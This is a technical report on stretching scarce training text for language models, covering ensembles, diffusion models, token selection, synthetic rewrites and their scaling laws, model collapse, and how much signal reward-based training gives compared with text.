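A student can even beat a teacher of its own size. A single model with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.44 when the student also trained on the real text. Without the real text, the student's loss was 4.07. One explanation, from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, and so acts like a small ensemble.

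Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reduced the compute needed to train the ensemble. Their method raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two passes and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. The high rate moves the model away from its previous solution, so the copies differ. Each new copy also learns to match the probabilities of the one before it, and the method uses a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average. With a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens of FineWeb, it needed about 56 passes to match eight separate models that used 256 passes in total.

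Mandal and colleagues report a data efficiency of 12.9 for their longest run and about 10 for the ordinary ensemble. They used a different reference method from Kim and colleagues, so these figures do not show that the new ensemble is more than twice as good as the older one. The benchmark also comes from Q Labs, the company where most of the team works. The comparison of passes is more informative because both methods used the same text and model design.

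### A test on mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which had already finished ordinary pretraining. They continued its training on 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a collection of mathematical web pages and measured its average score on three mathematics tests.

| Continued training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3 |
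| Published settings | 4 billion | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5 |
| Smaller batches, four passes | 4 billion | 35.8 |
| The same, ensemble of eight | 4 billion | 40.6 |
| Published settings, one model | 73 billion | 39.2 |

The ensemble beat a model trained on the whole collection, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold reduction in the text needed. Training it took modestly more computation, since eight models making four passes over 4 billion tokens process 128 billion tokens, or 1.75 times as many as one pass over the full collection.

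But ensembling contributed less than the figure suggests. Smaller batches, which update the model more often, added almost four points on their own. The model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use these smaller batches, and with better settings it might have beaten the ensemble. Llama had also already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, so the saving applies to specialising an existing model, not to training one from scratch.

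An even simpler way to avoid running eight models in this setting was to average their parameters into a single model, which scored 41.3, slightly better than the ensemble. The models shared a starting point, so their parameters remained compatible. Averaging models trained from scratch gave results close to random guessing.

### Many prediction tasks from one text

Researchers can change what a model has to predict instead of how it trains. A next-token model always predicts from left to right, so the phrase "all the fish" gives it three tasks, one for each word. A masked language model predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. It might predict "the" from "all" and "fish", from either word alone, or from neither. Each of the three words can be predicted from four different sets of visible words, so the same phrase gives 12 tasks. A passage of *n* tokens gives *n* × 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>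 tasks, so the model rarely gets the same one twice, even after hundreds of passes over it.

Masked diffusion models extend this to generating text. For each training passage, the program draws a masking rate *t* between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability *t*, and computes the loss on the hidden tokens only. It divides this loss by *t*, so that passages with few hidden tokens count as much as those with many. The model generates text by starting with a fully masked passage and filling it in over several steps.

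When text is plentiful, the extra tasks make training less efficient. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that for the same compute, the best diffusion model uses two to five times as much text as the best next-token model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) cites an estimate that diffusion may take up to 16 times as much compute as next-token training when each token appears once.

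*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) compared models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 billion and 96 billion were unique. Repetition reversed the ranking, with diffusion models beating next-token models when unique text was scarce. The paper claims that diffusion models were more than three times as data-efficient. They can also benefit from far more passes over the same text. A formula that Ni and colleagues fitted to more than 21,000 runs predicts that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss began to rise.

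The advantage in these comparisons could have come from diffusion itself or from weak regularization of the next-token models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations with models of 0.6 billion parameters, trained for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. An ordinary next-token model averaged 46.8% on six tests, and a diffusion model averaged 48.1%. A next-token model that still predicted from left to right, but had random tokens hidden from its input, averaged 48.0%, so hiding tokens accounted for nearly all of the difference.

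Ordinary regularization did even better. A next-token model reached 50.0% with weight decay raised to 0.5, and 51.3% with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal signals at each step so that the model can't depend on any one of them.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* then trained both kinds of model with strong weight decay. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

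| Model | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The large gap seen under the usual setting disappeared. The remaining difference does not prove that next-token models are better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss. Results at 140 million and 664 million parameters were similar. So most of diffusion's reported advantage came from poor settings for the next-token models, at least at these sizes.

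Masking tokens still helps a little when weight decay is already strong. In the same paper, next-token models trained on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked. Masking lowered the loss by 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, which was roughly equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text. The largest improvement on a test was ten points on yes-or-no reading questions, but this overstates the benefit because the model without masking had scored 45%, below chance.

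### Looking further ahead and skipping tokens

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens at each position. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta (2024) gave a shared network several output layers, one for the next token, one for the token after it, and so on. A model that has to predict four tokens ahead must represent where the passage is going, because the last word or two aren't enough. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. However, small models did worse with multi-token prediction, and the benefits were much less clear on ordinary language than on code.

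The method changes how much the training rewards planning ahead. It doesn't add any new targets, since every future token is already the next token at a later position. DeepSeek trained its 2024 V3 model with a version that predicts one additional token, partly because the extra predictions can speed up text generation. Neither result shows how much text the method saves when text is scarce.

Another approach removes target tokens from which the model would learn little. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on individual tokens while a model with about 1 billion parameters continued training on mathematical web pages. The loss stayed low on about half of the tokens, stayed high on 11%, and fell clearly on only 26%.

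To find useful tokens in advance, they trained a reference model on a small, carefully chosen collection. They then scored each token by its excess loss:

$$\text{excess loss} = L_{\text{current model}} - L_{\text{reference model}}.$$

A token scores near zero if both models predict it well or if neither can predict it, as with a random digit. A high score means that the better-informed model predicts the token much better than the current model does, so the score is a practical estimate of the learning signal. The Rho-1 models trained only on the highest-scoring 60% to 70% of tokens. After 15 billion tokens of continued training, 3% of DeepSeekMath's total, and further fine-tuning, they matched DeepSeekMath, a specialised mathematics model, on a standard test.

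That 3% isn't a data efficiency in Kim and colleagues' sense, because the two projects began with different pretrained models and Rho-1 also drew on what its reference model had learned from the curated collection. Selection mainly saves training steps by avoiding wasted compute on unhelpful tokens, but it doesn't help the model learn more from the useful ones.

*Token Cleaning* (2025) later applied similar scores to fine-tuning examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* describes how Wang and colleagues (2025) used token selection as a form of regularization, masking predictable tokens in the input during repeated passes over a small specialised dataset.

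### The comparison with children

Children learn a language from far fewer words than any of these models does. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition in training models on small datasets, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is trained on more than 100,000 times as much language.

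BabyLM tests how much of this gap better methods can close. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and the tests cover grammar and basic language understanding. In the first round in 2023, the best entries used a masked-model design called LTG-BERT. On these tests, they outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner combined masked and next-token prediction. Entries that used more compute generally did better, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that more compute can partly make up for having less text.

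These results are good evidence that a model can learn grammar from little text, but much weaker evidence that it could learn everything else from 100 million words. A 13-year-old speaks fluently but doesn't know organic chemistry, contract law and forty programming languages. No learning method can recover a fact from text that doesn't contain it, so a model with broad knowledge needs text on many subjects, however efficiently it learns.

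Guessing experiments suggest that people have a higher next-token loss than language models. People are therefore not more efficient than language models by the measure that pretraining minimises. They are more efficient at some of the abilities that developers want, such as applying a new idea after a few examples, but next-token loss captures those abilities poorly.

A child also learns from sight, touch and conversation, and can ask a question when something is unclear. Adding images has not closed the gap in BabyLM so far. No entry in its 2024 image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines. Evolution also gives children a head start. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store a library of text, but it could encode a much better way of learning than a randomly initialised transformer has. If so, such a method exists, but developers would still need a way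 to find it.

### How much time a gain buys

A one-time gain in data efficiency postpones a shortage by the time that demand takes to grow by the same factor. With demand growing by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year, a gain of *G* buys

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln \sqrt{5}}\ \text{years}.$$

| Method | Gain | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| Masked inputs added to strong weight decay | 1.3 | 4 months |
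| Strong weight decay, trained model | 2.09 | 11 months |
| Ensemble of five, trained models | 3.75 | 20 months |
| Unlimited ensemble, extrapolated | 5.17 | 2 years |

These estimates assume that gains measured on at most a few hundred million tokens carry over to trillions, and that developers can afford the extra compute. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year, in line with the supply of chips, demand for text would grow by only 1.6 times a year, and a fivefold gain would offset about three and a half years of that growth. At the current growth rate, even a 100,000-fold gain, enough for a model to learn from as little language as a child encounters, would offset only about 14 years.

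## Experiments on training with text written by models

A developer who runs short of natural text can have a model write more. There is a reason from information theory to doubt that this helps. A model's output depends on its training text and on random draws, and random draws contain no information about the world. If *W* stands for the state of the world, *T* for the natural text and *S* for what a model trained only on *T* writes, then

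$$I(W;\,T,S) = I(W;\,T),$$

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The natural and synthetic text together contain no more information about the world than the natural text alone.

Even so, synthetic text often improves a model, and there are four possible explanations. The model that generated the text may be stronger and have learned from text outside *T*, in which case the equation does not apply. The synthetic text may present the same content in a form that is easier to learn from. A checker, such as a program that runs generated code, may discard mistakes, and its verdicts are new information. The generating model can also work out and state what a text only implies. If a biography gives Marie Curie's dates as November 1867 to July 1934, a model can work out that she died at 66. A sentence stating her age adds no information in the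 sense of the equation, but a model trained on that sentence can learn her age without doing the subtraction.

A developer who is building the most capable model yet has no stronger model to learn from, so it matters which explanation is right.

### Textbooks and rewritten web pages

Early projects trained models on text generated by a stronger model. In 2023, Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-3.5 to generate textbooks and exercises, which they used to train the first of the small phi models. It did as well as larger models on some tasks. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with this approach. It requires a model that can produce good teaching material on each subject, which makes generating billions of tokens expensive. The developer also chooses the topics, so it is unclear whether the phi models did well because the text was good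 or because the topics suited the tests.

Rewritten text takes its facts from existing web pages, so a smaller and cheaper model can produce it, and its topics are as varied as the web's. Maini and colleagues split pages from C4 into passages of up to 300 tokens, because rewriting longer ones often lost information. They had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rewrite the passages in four styles: for a toddler, like Wikipedia, in terse and difficult language, or as questions and answers. They trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. The original text exposed the models to the typos and clutter of real web pages.

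A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 85 billion tokens of original text averaged 47.4% on eight tests of general understanding. Adding rewrites raised the average to 49.4%, whereas doubling the original text to 170 billion tokens made no difference. About two-fifths of the gain came from a single test, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Adding rewrites also lowered perplexity by more than 10% on average across 21 kinds of text other than C4, but perplexity on C4 rose slightly because the training text no longer matched it as closely.

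Rewriting also uses compute that could have gone to more training. *RePro* (2025), which describes a later rewriting method, accounts for this in one test by giving the natural-text model extra training that matched the compute used for rewriting, in the form of four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens of a 72-billion-token collection. The model trained with rewrites still did better in all five categories of tasks, though the test covered only models of about 1 billion parameters.

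### Writing out the reasoning behind a text

Writers leave out much of what they knew and thought while writing. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini fill this in for mathematical web pages. They split the pages into short chunks and gave the model each chunk along with the text before it. The model then wrote down the background knowledge and reasoning that lead from the earlier text to the chunk. For example, where a page on statistics tells readers to shift their data so that the mean is zero, the added passage explains why the method fails otherwise.

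The researchers continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the expanded pages. About half the time, they placed the added reasoning before its chunk, so that the model learned to reason first and use the result. Otherwise they placed it after the chunk, so that the model learned to infer the reasoning from the finished text.

TinyLlama scored 5.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on the original pages alone, and 25.4% after training with the added reasoning. Training on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages gave 19.4%, about 70% of that improvement. The teacher model, GPT-4o-mini, is much better at mathematics than TinyLlama, so much of the improvement could come from its knowledge.

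In a second experiment, Ruan and colleagues largely removed the teacher. After a small amount of initial instruction, the model wrote the reasoning itself. It generated several candidates for each chunk and favoured those that best explained the real text according to its own probabilities. The researchers then trained the model on the results and had it write again. Its MATH scores and its predictions improved over at least three rounds, and generating more candidates helped. This is better evidence that computation can extract more from a fixed text, since the text itself was used to check the reasoning.

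### How much of the text to rewrite

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, extended the scaling law to rewrites. With φ as the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and *U* as the number of unique natural tokens, their law is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(\varphi) + P(1-\varphi)^{s}\left(\frac{(1-\varphi)D}{U}-1\right)_{+}.$$

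The first two terms come from the Chinchilla law. The last adapts the overfitting penalty from Lovelace and colleagues. It is zero as long as no natural token repeats, and it shrinks as rewrites take the place of repeated text. The main change is that the loss floor *E* now depends on φ. With the fitted constants it is close to

$$E(\varphi) \approx E_0 - \lambda_n \ln(1-\varphi) - \lambda_s \ln \varphi,$$

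apart from two small corrections that keep it finite when φ is 0 or 1.

This formula treats the test text as a mixture of passages that resemble natural text and passages that resemble rewrites. If 30% of the training tokens are rewrites, an ideal model gives the natural-looking passages only 70% of the probability it would otherwise give them, so its loss on them rises. Its loss on the rewrite-like passages falls. The constants λ<sub>*n*</sub> and λ<sub>*s*</sub> are the weights of the two kinds, and the floor is lowest when

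$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_n+\lambda_s} = \frac{0.0113}{0.0241+0.0113} \approx 0.32.$$

The corrections raise this to 0.33, which would be the best share if rewriting were free. In fact the rewriter has to read each source token and write a new one, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each. With *N<sub>r</sub>* parameters in the rewriter, the total compute is

$$C = 6ND + 4N_r\,\varphi D.$$

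Roberts and colleagues used rewrites by SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model from Hugging Face. With a budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the best model to train has about 0.3 billion parameters, and producing a rewritten token takes almost four times as much compute as training on it. With 10²² FLOP, the best model has 22 billion parameters, and producing a token takes about 5% as much compute as training on it. The best share of rewrites therefore rises from under 10% at the smaller budget to 32% at the larger one.

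The natural text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. SmolLM2 had rewritten the pages as mathematical explanations, tables, tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions. The researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They then tested it at 33 times that compute by training four models with 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each, varying only the share of rewrites. The main measure was Paloma, a collection of held-out text from 16 sources, including Wikipedia, social media and computer code.

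| Model | Paloma, bits per byte | Mathematics, bits per byte | Code, bits per byte | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% rewrites | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| SmolLM2, tuned to follow instructions | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |
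| SmolLM2 before that tuning | 0.943 | 0.707 | 0.399 | 61.7% |

The predicted share did best on Paloma, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. Accuracy on mostly exam-style questions barely changed. It is also uncertain how much natural text the rewrites were worth, since one version of the fit implies that a model without rewrites would need 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture, and another implies 12 times.

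The model with 32% rewrites had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the rewriter's ability does not cap what a model can learn from its rewrites. That seems right, but the comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had 13 times as many parameters as the rewriter, and the model trained without rewrites already beat the rewriter on 6 sources. The comparison also used the tuned version of SmolLM2, which predicts ordinary text less well than the original. The original had a lower loss than the model with 32% rewrites on 13 of the 16 sources.

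Much of the improvement probably came from the rewriter's own knowledge. A third of the gain on Paloma came from Paloma's one source of computer code, and the rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on large collections of code and mathematics, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. Formatting may also have contributed, since at most 0.8% of the lines in the rewrites were code, while many belonged to lists or tables.

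Rewrites helped much less when the natural text was better. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, which gave lower losses in every matched comparison, the estimated best share of rewritten text fell to about 8%. The estimated gain, ignoring the resources used for rewriting, was 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.083 for FineWeb-Edu.

### Rewriting without a stronger teacher

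A rewriter that has seen more code than the corpus contains can add skills to the corpus, while one that has seen only the corpus can at most present the same content in more forms. To test the effect of new forms alone, Roberts and colleagues limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They trained a rewriter for one pass over this text and taught it to rewrite documents using 4,000 samples by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The rewriter produced many versions of the same documents, and the researchers trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The natural text could repeat, but each rewrite appeared only once.

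The experiments covered four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, with compute budgets equivalent to 3 to 24 passes over the natural text. At every size, the best mixture of natural text and rewrites beat the best model trained on natural text alone. With 3 billion parameters and the largest budget, the loss from training on natural text alone fell to 1.24 bits per byte, then rose to 1.51 by the end of the run. The best mixture reached about 1.16. It was 71% rewrites and combined about five passes over the natural text with 58 billion tokens of rewrites, or nearly 12 new versions of the whole corpus.

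Little of this gain can have come from GLM-5.2's samples, which made up only 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the corpus. The rewrites were also not especially accurate, since some published examples contain arithmetic mistakes or invented details, and one contradicts its source.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Roberts and colleagues scaled all their training settings from one small reference run and did not retune them for many passes over the data. Their natural-text models began to overfit after about three passes. Kim and colleagues greatly reduced this problem with strong weight decay, so a better-tuned baseline might close part of the gap. The benefit also depended on the task. On exam-style questions, the 3-billion-parameter model did better without rewrites at budgets of up to six passes, and the smallest model did better without them at all but one budget.

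Roberts and colleagues cite other evidence that a rewriter does not need to be strong. Maini and colleagues kept most of their gain when they replaced Mistral-7B with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. In 2025 a team led by Maini trained on trillions of tokens and found little further benefit from rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model that wrote the text on the pretraining corpus itself, and its text still improved a 3-billion-parameter model. The teacher in Kim and colleagues' self-distillation also had no outside text to draw on.

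These experiments support both uses of synthetic text, but the evidence for stretching a corpus without a stronger teacher comes from small models and small corpora. A teacher adds skills that are new to the corpus, though it learned them from other data. To add facts or skills that no existing text or model supplies, a developer needs another source of information, such as a test of whether a generated solution works.

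### The value of a rewrite in new tokens

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put the different ways of stretching a corpus on one scale. If *D* is the number of new tokens and *D′* the number of tokens derived from them, their law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D+\eta D')^{\beta}}.$$

The derived tokens can be repeats, paraphrases or text from a distillation teacher. The factor η is their value relative to new text, from 0 (useless) to 1 (equally good). So far, Qin and colleagues have measured η only for repeats and paraphrases, with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters.

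As in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repetition, the total benefit levels off at *R\** extra effective tokens for every unique one. Qin and colleagues found that this ceiling is not constant but falls with model size and with the ratio of tokens to parameters:

$$R^{*} = K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho} N^{\sigma}.$$

Here *K*, ρ and σ are fitted constants, and both exponents are negative. At 20 new tokens per parameter, the published values give roughly these ceilings.

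| Parameters | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

On this extrapolation, unlimited paraphrasing would help a model with 7 billion parameters only as much as 3% more text would. Roberts and colleagues dispute the extrapolation, citing the gain they measured with 22 billion parameters.

The choice of test text may explain much of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues measured loss on documents from the same collection as their training text, and paraphrases make the training text less like those documents. Roberts and colleagues averaged loss over many sources unlike FineWeb-Edu. On C4, Wikipedia and RefinedWeb, which are closer to FineWeb-Edu, they estimated that the best share of rewrites was zero for budgets of up to about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even at 10²² FLOP, using 32% rewrites changed the loss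 on these three sources by no more than 0.01 bits per byte. Rewriting seems to help mainly on text that differs from a model's natural training data.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, a system that trains its rewriter to produce useful text rather than keeping it fixed. The small rewriter paraphrases documents or turns them into other forms, such as questions and answers. SynPro scores each output for quality, faithfulness to its source and influence on the model being pretrained. To estimate influence, it briefly trains the current model on a reference set of instruction tasks and measures how much the loss on the rewritten text falls. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the rewriter more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Whenever pretraining stops improving the model, SynPro updates the rewriter,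 adds fresh rewrites to the training data and continues, for about three rounds.

Yu and Xiong trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters with a tenth of the natural text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Matching SynPro's results took 3.4 to 5.2 times as much new text as matching those of plain repetition. If gains of this size held for frontier models, they would postpone a text shortage by one and a half to two years, given the growth in demand assumed earlier.

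However, Yu and Xiong measured these gains by average accuracy on nine tests, not by loss. Their 2-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6%, slightly above the 57.8% for a model trained on the same number of tokens, all new. It did much better on a set of common-sense questions (47% against 42%) but worse on choosing the right continuation of a passage (54% against 56%). Turning documents into questions and answers probably prepared the model for the form of the tests, so the gain is a less reliable measure of how much it learned from the text.

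The checks on the rewriter were important. Leaving out the faithfulness score cut the 400-million-parameter model's gain from 5.2 to 2.1. Extra training raised the share of the rewriter's questions and answers that agreed with the source from 35% to 96%. A stronger teacher may still have contributed to the gain, because the rewriter had already learned from other text, and labels from Google's Gemini helped train the model that judged faithfulness.

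### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic text is model collapse, in which models lose diversity and accuracy as developers train each generation on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024. *Future of AI Models* (2025) summarises their explanation, which is that a limited sample of a model's output overrepresents common content and underrepresents rare content.

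Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents includes 100 rare facts, each in a different document. A model that has learned the collection perfectly writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a given rare fact. The probability that none of them contains it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If each later model trains only on the documents written by the one before it, it cannot recover the missing facts. About 37 of the 100 facts are gone after one generation, 53 after two and 84 after ten. A fact that appears in 100 of the original documents is practically certain to survive, so the average document still looks normal after most of the rare facts are gone.

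Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse is avoidable if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. In the example, no fact can vanish if the original 1,000 documents stay in the training set. The random errors in how often each fact appears also stop growing. Let *p* be the share of documents with a particular fact and *n* the number of documents in each generation. If each generation replaces the last, the variance of that share grows by about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* every time, at least at first. If the generations accumulate, the first synthetic batch is only half of the training set, the next only a third, and so on. Variance depends on the square of these fractions, so over unlimited generations it comes to at most

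$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\cdots\right) \approx 0.64\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

which is less than the error from a single generation of replacement.

Later papers agree that replacing all real data with synthetic data is dangerous, but they differ on how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that complete replacement leads to collapse for data that follow a bell curve, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), by contrast, reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that the share of real data has to stay high enough to prevent it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) builds on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' setup and reduces the share of real data from 100% to 15% over six stages. It measures how many rounds a model lasts before its performance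 drops below a set threshold.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the literature. Under the strictest, any increase in loss compared with training on real data alone counts as collapse. By that definition, Maini and colleagues' models would have collapsed on C4, where their perplexity rose slightly, even though they did better on most other tests. Other definitions require rare content to disappear or the scaling law to change. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) requires the loss to be significantly higher than with the same amount of natural data. That standard is useful for a developer who could still get more natural text, but too strict for one who has run out and would otherwise have to repeat old text.

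Rewriting carries less risk than the replacement experiments suggest, because each rewrite starts from a natural document. A rare fact in that document is in the rewriter's prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate it by chance, although a poor rewriter may still drop it. Yu and Xiong tested this by sorting natural documents into eight groups by meaning and checking which groups the paraphrases fell into. With the trained rewriter, 99% of paraphrases stayed in the same group as their source, compared with 42% with the untrained one. The trained rewriter's paraphrases were still somewhat more predictable than natural text, so a little diversity was lost. Accumulating rewrites also helped, as the gain fell from 5.2 to 2.8 when the researchers kept only the newest ones.

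Natural text also remains valuable in the mixture. In Roberts and colleagues' largest runs, training on rewrites alone removed almost all of the improvement on Paloma. Developers can keep using web pages from before late 2022, but to cover later events and discoveries, they have to separate human from machine writing in newer crawls.

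## Reward-based training: how much signal it gives compared with text

Developers can also train a model on its own attempts at tasks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 if a maths answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

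Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a widely used method, subtracts the average reward of 0.25 from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Many versions then rescale these numbers. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. For a right attempt, this is the same update as next-token training on the model's own text, multiplied by 0.75. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so training also reinforces any mistaken steps in an attempt that reached the right answer.

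### Bits per attempt and bits per token

If the model succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The result is most informative when success and failure are equally likely.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
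| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.6% |

The philosopher Toby Ord compares the information gained from reward-based training and next-token prediction in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking out one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but for most of pretraining the model already predicts its text fairly well, so Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits. A text of 10,000 tokens would therefore provide about 30,000 bits. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single pass-or-fail reward worth at most 1 bit, and an agent working on a long software task may write a million.

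Rewards compare slightly worse with text when compute is included. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, and in reward training the model also has to generate the token, which takes about 2 more. Generation also uses chips less efficiently than processing existing text does.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses the same count to predict that a model should need very few adjustable numbers to store what it learns from reward-based training. Researchers there trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the run supplies about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The researchers froze the model and trained only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, with 3 million parameters. This worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. The result fits the prediction, although a small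 adapter might also be enough if training only brought out abilities the model already had.

### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If all 16 attempts get the same reward, subtracting the average reward leaves zero for each, and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 0.1%, this happens about 98% of the time. An untrained model that picks at random from 128,000 tokens would produce a given three-token answer about once in 2 × 10¹⁵ attempts. Next-token training doesn't have this problem, because the text supplies the right token even if the model gave it almost no probability.

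*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining must first raise the success rate to a useful level. Ordinary web text contains few examples of a model using tools or working through a long task. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model does next-token prediction on text that resembles the tasks it will later attempt, so reward training creates demand for more specialised text.

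Text is also a far better source of facts than reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions about the company's internal documents, which the model had never seen. It scored 18% before training on the documents and 43% afterwards. A model could in principle learn such facts by guessing and being rewarded for correct answers, but almost none of its early guesses would be right.

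### Does the comparison of bits hold up?

Ord's 3 bits per token include surprise that no model could remove. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could lower its loss by only another 0.032 nats (0.046 bits) per token with unlimited text. By this measure, 10,000 tokens contain about 460 bits of learning signal, not 30,000. Other fits to the same family of training runs give between 190 and 1,200 bits. These estimates remove most of the gap, but text still provides hundreds of times as much signal as reward-based training.

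Ord supports the higher figure by noting that GPT-4's parameters could store about 3 bits per training token, but storage capacity doesn't show how much the model learned.

For a single skill, rewards can supply more information than text. In the earlier example of a rare skill, learning it lowered the loss by 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits, on each token that required it. If one token in a million requires the skill, 10,000 tokens of text contain on average only 0.065 bits about it. One attempt at a task that depends on the skill supplies up to 1 bit, about 15 times as much, if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the attempt and the text supply about the same amount. If one token in 10,000 requires the skill, the text supplies 6.5 bits, more than any single attempt. Rewards therefore have the largest advantage over text for skills that are rare in text but that the model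 can already perform some of the time.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains the advantage in terms of signal and noise. Updates from text train the model to predict everything, including details irrelevant to the task, while updates from rewards all concern success at the task. The essay says that reward training can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. It doesn't measure the noise, and it acknowledges that reward updates are noisy too, because a single reward applies to thousands of tokens and the model has no direct way to tell which of them mattered.

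In reward-based training, the model also learns from its own mistakes. Its attempts contain many errors that only it would make, and text by skilled authors rarely shows how to recover from them.

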